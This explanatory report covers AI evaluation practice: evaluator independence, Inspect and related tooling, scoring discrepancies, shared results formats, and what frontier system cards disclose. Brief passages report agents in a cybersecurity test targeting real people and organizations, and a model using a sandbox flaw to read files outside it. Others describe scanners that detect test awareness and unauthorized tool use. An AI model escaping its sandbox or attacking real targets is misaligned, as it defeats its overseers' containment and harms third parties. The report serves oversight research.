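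A completed checklist may also miss the problem it was meant to catch. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 asks whether evaluators work for the developer "simultaneously", which leaves out recent jobs and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 question although one evaluator was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman learned this from the disclosure section of METR's own report, which went further than the question required. A less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the job talks.

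There are reasonable replies to the complaint about the number of documents. Some differ in audience or scope. The planning checklist is for organizations that do not know how to begin an evaluation, while Apollo's principles cover only the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. Evaluation Cards combines existing records, so not every developer has to fill in another form.

In 2025, NeurIPS required authors to describe their datasets in Croissant's basic format, and most accepted papers did. Extra fields on how people collected the data and what biases it might have were optional, and hardly anyone filled them in. NeurIPS concluded that authors needed clearer instructions and better software. It also made the extra fields compulsory for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026).

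Making forms mandatory gets them filled in, but their effect on quality is less certain. In a survey about the 2025 rules, 58% of the authors who responded thought the new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and 11% of those had not looked at the datasets themselves.

The AI Evaluator Forum cannot stop developers from choosing evaluators who ignore AEF-1, whereas a conference can reject a paper that lacks the required form. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Such a body could require accredited evaluators to follow a common standard, but developers would still need a reason to hire only them.

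## What tools and data formats followed?

Evaluation software can automatically record many of the details included in checklists, because the test can't run without them. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and Stanford's HELM are two widely used packages that predate the calls for a science of evaluations. Each collects many benchmarks in one codebase, so evaluators can test different models using the same procedure.

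In 2023 the two packages gave very different scores on what was nominally the same test. Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard on the EleutherAI harness, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) explains, the cause was the software. The harness, HELM and the code from MMLU's creators all used the same questions and nearly identical prompts, but each had its own rule for deciding which option the model had chosen:

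- The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other word was more probable than all four.
- HELM took the text that the model produced, so anything other than the right letter scored zero.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each letter followed by its text.

| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI harness |
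|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B under two of the rules and lost under the third. GPT-NeoX 20B scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, except on the harness. Contributors to the harness then changed it to match the original code.

HELM's team made such gaps easier to trace. When Mai and Liang compared developers' MMLU scores with their own in 2024, they published every raw prompt and prediction. They used the same prompts for every model except Claude, whose developer had objected to HELM's uniform prompts.

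### One task in Inspect

AISI made its evaluation software, Inspect, public in spring 2024. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the release to 21 April, and the UK government announced it on 10 May in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). In the announcement, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said open-source AI developers had inspired the platform, including the projects behind two of EleutherAI's model families. The announcement does not mention Apollo Research's January call, and three months would have been a short time to build such a platform in response.

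An early version of the documentation for AISI's *Inspect* uses the Sally-Anne test as its example. Psychologists use this test to check whether a person understands that someone else can hold a false belief. The evaluator writes a short file that names a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a table of questions and target answers. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry". Anyone with the file can test another model on the same questions by changing the model's name in one command. For multiple-choice tests, Inspect can shuffle the options in an order that later runs can reproduce exactly.

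The solver is everything the software does to get an answer. Here it tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticize it. An evaluator can replace these steps with an agent that has tools, without changing the questions. The prompt and scaffold are in the file, so others can read and rerun them, which helps address the complaint that scores depend on unreported prompts and scaffolds. Inspect can also cap an agent's messages, tokens, time or cost, so the budget is an explicit setting.

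The scorer compares the answer with the target. The answers to these stories are free text, so the example uses a language model to judge whether they match. Inspect can calculate a standard error along with the accuracy, so evaluators can add error bars with little extra work. According to Inspect's current documentation, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another grader. Automated graders may favour answers from their own model family, so it is better to change this default when comparing models.

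Inspect saves the results in a log, and a viewer shows each question with the model's reply. An evaluator can read the replies marked wrong and see whether the model misread the question or the grader made a mistake. Anyone who opened a few replies would have seen that Anthropic's score of 0 for bias was misleading, because the models were not answering the questions.

### Who uses it?

Some of the organizations that had asked for better evaluations now run theirs on Inspect. AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, reports that Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial. It also quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. AISI chose these testimonials, but CAISI separately says that it uses Inspect.

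In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire reports that more than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect by November 2024, including some from other government institutes and leading AI companies. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed. These counts show that Inspect grew well beyond one government team, though they don't measure how many people use the software.

JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, announced a companion library of ready-made tests called Inspect Evals, which AISI built with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Organizations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant that few outsiders checked the code. The library let evaluators run agent benchmarks such as GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench with a single command, and it now has over 200 evaluations.

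The Inspect Evals library at first invited anyone to contribute. By September 2026 a London nonprofit, Generality Labs, maintained it and accepted code only from people it had approved in advance, according to the library's package page (*Inspect Evals*, 2026). Others can list their own tests in a register, or report a fault and upload the log that shows it. The change probably makes the code easier to check but the library less open.

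The Engineering Playbook covers the rest of what a testing organization needs in five layers: an evaluation framework, isolation for risky tests, controlled access to model providers, a platform for researchers, and enough computing power to host the largest open models. AISI wrote that teams had been developing most of this from scratch. The playbook links to code only where AISI has made it public, so a new institute would still have to build or buy some of the parts.

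### Containing agents and reading their records

An agent under test may run any command, including a harmful one. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes three add-ons that isolate agents to different degrees, up to a full virtual machine for high-risk tests. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. Under the accompanying guidance, evaluators decide separately which tools the agent gets, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the agent can reach over a network. AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the toolkit. The toolkit protects only against what the evaluator decides to block. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access, and agents targeted real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

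Reading every transcript by hand takes too long when there are thousands. Inspect Scout, which AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs, searches them with separate "scanners" for refusals, signs that the model recognized the test, and attempts to use tools the evaluator had not provided. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps, which include reading some transcripts before designing a scanner and checking the scanner's results against human judgments. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool also reads records from other systems, such as Claude Code, so evaluators can use it without running their tests in Inspect.

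Transluce used a similar tool that it makes, Docent, to investigate a drop in scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex with the same scaffold. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a gap of 11.4 points when Transluce reran the test. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. This does not prove that the newer model is better, because excluding tasks where either model ran out of time removes many of the slow ones, but it does make the leaderboard's ranking a poor guide to which model is more capable.

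A single run can also be too long to follow. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, builds on Scout and turns a transcript into a timeline of events, token use and the activity of helper agents. Language models label each phase of the work, and the reviewer can click a label to see the passage behind it. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, worry that evaluators who use language models this way have many choices to make and could end up with the interpretation they wanted. Evaluators using the tool therefore record the task's context and the possible labels in a file that they can reuse for similar tests.

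Their demonstration was an AI research task that used almost 13 million tokens. The agents spent most of their effort running things and writing the manuscript, and showed little sign of a sustained attempt to come up with hypotheses. This single run is weak evidence about AI agents in general, but a score for the finished paper would not have shown how the agents spent their effort.

### When has a model had enough attempts?

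Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, so tasks with clear results get as many runs as uncertain ones. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a package that adjusts the number of runs as results come in. It keeps a credible interval for each task and for each group of tasks, using the same kind of layered statistics as HiBayES. It stops when an interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it requires more data, because a single success may be what a test of dangerous capabilities is meant to detect.

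Pilditch tested the optstop package in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), using 200 questions with ten planned attempts at each. Across nine settings, optstop cut between 57% and 97% of the runs and led to the same overall conclusions as the full 2,000 runs. A 97% cut leaves about 60 runs, so at least 140 of the questions were never asked in that setting. This is acceptable for estimating an average if the questions are asked in random order, but it can't show which questions the model can answer.

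The trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, but AISI built optstop mainly because of the cost of much longer evaluations, some of which need hundreds of millions of tokens. Evaluators plan fewer repeats of these, so optstop can cut fewer runs, but each one it cuts saves more. Cautious evaluators can first use a "shadow mode" that reports the possible saving without stopping anything.

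### A common format for results

Each evaluation package saves its results in its own way, and many scores appear only in papers or blog posts. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for these results. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to read the score, including whether higher is better. It can also include the individual questions and replies. Converters translate files from HELM, the EleutherAI harness and Inspect into this format.

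*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 4 May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. Many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports the project team's estimate that reproducing the results could cost up to $370,000, not counting agents and repeated runs.

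The coalition accepts incomplete records, because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. It also keeps conflicting scores, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores can stay in the repository, each listed with the software that produced it.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, shows why the format has to define the score itself. The calculation starts from the model's total prediction error, L, on a passage:

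perplexity = e^(L / N)

Some software counts N in tokens and some in words. For Llama 2 7B on the same text, counting tokens gives 5.47 and counting words gives 8.79, although L is identical. A researcher who scored a compressed model one way and the original the other way could badly misjudge the effect of compression.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the results question by question. Most results agreed closely. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software altered the order of the rows. On another, the official replies from the Pythia models were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real replies with low scores. Common records made both problems visible, but researchers can't always explain a mismatch if nobody recorded how the model was served.

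Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, plans to base its own AI test records on the format. Another archive, OpenEval, stores more than 8 million individual responses in a single format of its own. Batzner and colleagues are working with similar projects to add those projects' results to the repository.

### What do published results leave out?

Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, is a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each score, it shows whether the reader has the settings needed to rerun the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports are comparable. It can also show what a label stands for. For example, GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a shorter test called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Reporting standards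 such as STREAM list information for developers to supply, whereas Evaluation Cards mainly assembles what is already public and gives no grades.

The EvalEval Coalition applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests, the coalition looked only for the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. For agents, it also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, and no record had either. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%.

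These figures cover only what was entered in the database. If a developer stated the temperature in a technical report but whoever uploaded the score left it out, the cards list it as missing. Some reasoning models also don't let users set a temperature. Still, readers who rely on public collections of scores lack this information either way, and the difference between developers and outsiders is hard to dismiss.

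The finding about documentation is weaker. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information that the coalition looked for, or about 3 of 28 items. The median is low mostly because most of that information comes from a separate set of automatically written descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A benchmark without one may still be well documented in its creators' own paper.

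The coalition also found that 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the coalition's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, which can produce a gap of that size on a test as small as GPQA Diamond. Chance probably explains some of the 94 disagreements, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings and the number of questions.

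### Can software make a test valid?

Hannah moved the sweater herself and knows where it is, so the question about it does not test whether a model understands false beliefs. The other sample question in Inspect's documentation is about where a pair of boots was at the beginning of the story, which tests memory. Such questions can be useful controls, but an average that includes them measures understanding of false beliefs less well than its name suggests. Inspect would run the test, calculate a standard error and save a complete log, but somebody still has to read the questions and compare them with the concept being tested, as Wallach and colleagues recommend.

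The same is true of faults in established benchmarks. Anyone can now run SWE-bench with one command, but that command applies the same hidden tests that OpenAI found were rejecting correct fixes. The EU's Code of Practice requires reproducibility, internal validity and external validity, and these tools help most with reproducibility. They help with internal validity when someone reads the transcripts and finds a broken task. External validity requires evidence from outside the test, such as what happens when people use the model.

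Shared software can also hide mistakes. Hugging Face found the MMLU problem because separately written programs gave different results. AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo all use Inspect, so a mistake in its code could affect all their results in the same way, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Such a mistake is easier to find because the code is public and many people work on it, but occasionally rerunning important tests in different software would be a better safeguard.

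## Did frontier developers change what they publish?

Frontier developers publish far more about their safety tests than they did in 2023, mainly in system cards, and some of the additions match what critics asked for. They still withhold much of what an outsider would need to check their conclusions.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, provides a baseline for comparison. More than 50 outside experts had looked for problems in the model, and the team that later became METR had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at this, but gave no success rate, number of attempts or threshold. It did disclose that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version.

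### What the newer cards contain

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table sets their findings beside two system cards from early September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model the company had broadly released. The columns cover different kinds of test, so the table cannot be used to rank the companies.

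| What a reader needs | Three reports, spring 2025 (chemical and biological benchmarks) | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (mainly biology tests) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (jailbreak and alignment tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Given for some tests, such as 33 questions in a private Anthropic test | Given for people and pathogens, but not beside the virology scores | Given for a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks |
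| Uncertainty | On the shared virology test, only Google DeepMind labelled its intervals | 95% intervals on two automated tests | 95% intervals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts |
| Elicitation | Partial in all three | Some tests used a version trained without refusals; people working with it had search and research tools | Jailbreak tests ran without production safeguards |
| Human baseline | On the virology test, given by OpenAI and Anthropic | Average expert score on virology; 57 people on an RNA task | Not relevant to most of these tests |
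| Outsiders | Built many of the tests | METR, Frontier Design Group and others | Gray Swan, on attacks hidden in outside content |
| Result that would change a decision | Anthropic gave a threshold for each test; no report explained what combination would change its conclusion | Thresholds for some tests, expert judgement for others | A definition of "Critical" hacking ability |

All three 2025 reports and Anthropic's 2026 card include a version of the virology test, which allows a closer comparison. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while the average expert scored 22.1%. Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated the software for this test, which reversed the ranking of two older models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%.

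Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. If it used all 322 questions of the published test, with one answer to each, every score would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Anthropic does not state the number of questions or attempts beside the scores, so readers have to assume both. It refers readers to earlier cards for a description of the test.

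Anthropic was more open about a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, while even the lower of two levels of concern required all ten. Anthropic then explained that the scoring program might reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically, and it plans to drop the test. It had described this sort of failure in a general essay about evaluation in 2023, but this warning appears next to a result that Anthropic used in a safety assessment, which makes it much more useful to readers.

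OpenAI has repeatedly corrected its card after publication. Its September change log lists revised scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after staff found they had set it up wrongly. The log also lists a new warning that the model may be unreliable in other settings even if no failures were observed. For attacks that run over several turns, OpenAI plotted results against the number of attempts allowed, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. This resembles AISI's practice of reporting a curve instead of a score at a single budget.

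### Can a score change a decision?

In one clear case, OpenAI changed what it published. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to the later card, OpenAI then encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and paused work that did not comply. The card also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

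Anthropic's thresholds for biology are harder to interpret. The virology threshold is the average expert score, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice that. It also passed the 80% mark on both longer virology tasks, scoring 81% and 87%. Anthropic already treated its earlier models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon and applied the matching protections, so these results could not change much.

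A model crosses the next threshold if it can substitute for the few specialists whose knowledge is now the main barrier to making new weapons. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the two teams with plant-disease specialists from the work of the three teams with generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

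Anthropic agreed with that interpretation but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing its lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That judgement may well be correct, since protecting a crop is a different task from making a weapon, and the specialists noticed a technical problem that the model had missed. However, every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it helped, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

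A similar exercise for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that this model did not cross the threshold either, but complains that outsiders cannot tell how high the numbers would have had to be to cross it. Anthropic could have said in advance which feasibility score, or how many days, would change its conclusion.

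A developer can publish a threshold and still judge a result inconclusive. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, the version without refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had raised them before seeing the score.

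Anthropic had already moved away from simple thresholds. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the version of the company's scaling policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model can be "ruled in" or "ruled out" and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, as well as a card for each new model. An overall assessment can take in more kinds of evidence than a threshold can, but it is also harder for an outsider to prove wrong.

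### Scoring the reports with STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, what result would rule that danger in or out, and an example question with an answer.
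- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the designers set the grading criteria, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people or with other graders.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to get the best performance.
- **Performance:** an average or similar figure, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
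- **Baseline:** how people did, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

For each criterion, a rubric lists the details that earn partial credit and the further details that earn full credit. A developer that considers something too dangerous to publish can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation. This seems a sensible answer to the secrecy problem, provided the body has time to do more than read a summary.

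Like California's SB 53, STREAM sets a standard for how developers report tests, but not for the tests themselves. An accurate report would still let readers see that a test was poor.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the three 2025 reports. Usually two of them scored each benchmark separately, and then all three researchers met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and only eight were met in full by any report. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-reported test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

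No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, described elicitation in full or stated what combination of evidence would have changed its conclusion. Public score collections have similar gaps. The EvalEval Coalition found that nearly all the results it examined were missing a setting needed to rerun the evaluation.

One of the auditors' examples shows how an omission can mislead. In the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers later used their recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but the recommended method was not yet public, so readers could not have known that the easier format might have hidden a gain.

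Their example for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less straightforward. Google DeepMind compared the model only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. For the virology test, though, they note that the human scores came from the harder version and the model's from the easier one, so that comparison favors the model.

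All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit cannot show whether the standard changed what companies publish. The reports are also not typical, because the auditors chose companies that already published an unusual amount. Other companies had released leading models with no report, or with a report that contained too little about these tests to score. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but three reports from one season are not enough to test that.

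### Are the error bars any better?

Companies publish charts comparing their models with competitors', which a standard developed for dangerous capabilities does not cover. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reviewed how developers and evaluators draw error bars in such charts. Most that showed error bars extended them one standard error either way, and most did not label them clearly.

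An error bar that extends one standard error either side of a score is designed to contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. If two equally precise scores have bars that just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, so the gap is 2/√2, or about 1.4, standard errors of the difference. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. For 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

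Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a plus-or-minus figure labelled only as a "range". Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in some views of its data but not in others. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals was METR's on time horizons, which drew them so faintly that they were easy to miss. The survey was informal and missed some better examples, such as the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which had labelled intervals in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also labelled 95% intervals in parts of their September 2026 cards.

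Anthropic labeled some benchmark charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo could not tell from this whether the bars showed a standard error or a confidence interval. "Within problems" may mean that Anthropic resampled the answers to each question but kept the questions fixed. If so, the bars apply only to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and they would have to be wider to cover similar new questions.

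Arawjo suggests replacing error bars with shaded bands that are solid across the 95% interval and fade towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers do not treat the edge as a sharp cutoff. Labelling the existing bars would be a much smaller change and would remove most of the confusion.

### Where developers report less

Reporting on social harms, by contrast, has declined. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, first published by Reuel and colleagues in November 2025, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations from outside sources. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

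Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what its infrastructure and models cost, and who moderated content. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said that such disclosures get low priority unless they satisfy a legal requirement or help people adopt the product.

The decline has exceptions. Anthropic's September card still has sections on political bias and on BBQ, the bias test that had given it a misleading score of zero some years earlier. A count of what companies publish also can't show what they test, since a company may still collect results it no longer publishes, though the effect on the public is much the same.

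The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which in 2025 included some new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, which suggests that companies have considerable choice over how much they disclose. The index covers training data, computing power and use after release as well as evaluation, so a company's overall score can fall while it improves its safety tests.

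### The evidence that outsiders cannot see

Longer cards do not help much if the company withholds the deciding evidence. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, but METR could state its main conclusions freely. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

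METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check how METR weighed it.

One reason Anthropic gave in September for not applying its threshold on automated research was that it saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate of 1.9 is close to a doubling, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because research can speed up without progress speeding up equally. In November, Anthropic again decided that its new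 model had not crossed the threshold, which Mowshowitz disputes. The public cannot examine the evidence for Anthropic's claim or METR's estimate.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, had the same weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on internal test suites and monitoring that Anthropic had not made public. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, which few other readers could have asked.

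Developers also still do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, in line with the 68% internal share that researchers found across the industry's cards. One external partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident, which it rated low in severity.

### Did the calls cause the changes?

The calls influenced the people who audit developers. McCaslin and colleagues cite Apollo Research's post and Weidinger and colleagues' work to explain why STREAM was needed, and the later audit cites AISI's elicitation protocol. The link is unusually direct for METR, which called for outside assessments of how developers use AI internally and then carried one out at Anthropic.

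It is harder to show that the calls changed the cards. In the introduction and the account of the biology tests in its September card, Anthropic cites its scaling policy and a compliance framework to explain its choices, and does not mention STREAM or any of the calls. But a company can adopt an idea without crediting it, and STREAM's consultation included people from frontier companies.

Several of the practices also predate the calls for them. OpenAI brought in outside testers for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, before Apollo's post. Anthropic set thresholds for its tests in September 2023. Meta published confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models in July 2024, some months before Miller's paper recommended them. Critics often recommend what the better developers already do, so their recommendations are easily mistaken for the cause of those practices.

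Miller's paper contributed at most to a slow and partial change at Anthropic, even though Miller works there. The company's report on Claude Opus 4, published six months after the paper, had no labelled intervals for the virology test. The September 2026 card includes them, and Anthropic calculated them by bootstrapping. That method fits Miller's general advice to report uncertainty, but it doesn't use the specific formulas in the paper.

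Law is a better-documented explanation. Anthropic says that its compliance framework exists to meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and that it engages outside evaluators as part of that framework. Reuel and colleagues' interviews also support this explanation, at least for social impacts. But outside testing is much older than either set of rules, which weakens it. The law probably makes it harder for companies to stop practices they started voluntarily, and may push them to keep better records.

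Competition gives companies reasons both to publish information and to withhold it. A company that wants customers to trust its benchmark results has a reason to explain them, and it can look careless if competitors publish more. But it may also withhold an effective elicitation method or a measure of its research speed because competitors could use the information. Anthropic's redactions are an example. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies prepare their reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes errors and omissions more likely.

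Developers made some changes because the old tests had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI introduced harder conversations, drawn from real use, after its standard safety tests became relatively saturated, and it retired two sets of tests for hidden instructions for the same reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's greater use of expert panels and week-scale estimates of working time may be due as much to the limits of the old tests as to any argument about validity. A developer learns little more from a multiple-choice test once its model beats the average expert by more than 35 points.

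Incidents also led developers to make changes that did not depend on papers about evaluation methods. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, and did so before it concluded that Astra might be a Critical risk. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

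STREAM's narrow scope allows a better test of the calls' influence. The standard appeared in August 2025 and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. If companies' reporting of those tests improved faster afterwards than their reporting of hacking tests, STREAM would be a likely cause, because the law, competition and the growing ability of models affect reporting of both kinds of test. The auditors' rubric would need some adaptation for hacking tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expected that to be fairly straightforward. Without such a comparison, the calls look like one influence among several. Auditors got a vocabulary and a checklist from them, but companies had a reason to respond because of their legal duties.

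### What developers now ask of a measure

By late 2026, developers were publishing measurements of their own progress as well as measurements of finished models. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic gave figures for each and plans to bring evaluators from several outside organizations into the company to check them.

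In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

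Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not register what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures that compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability:

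| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

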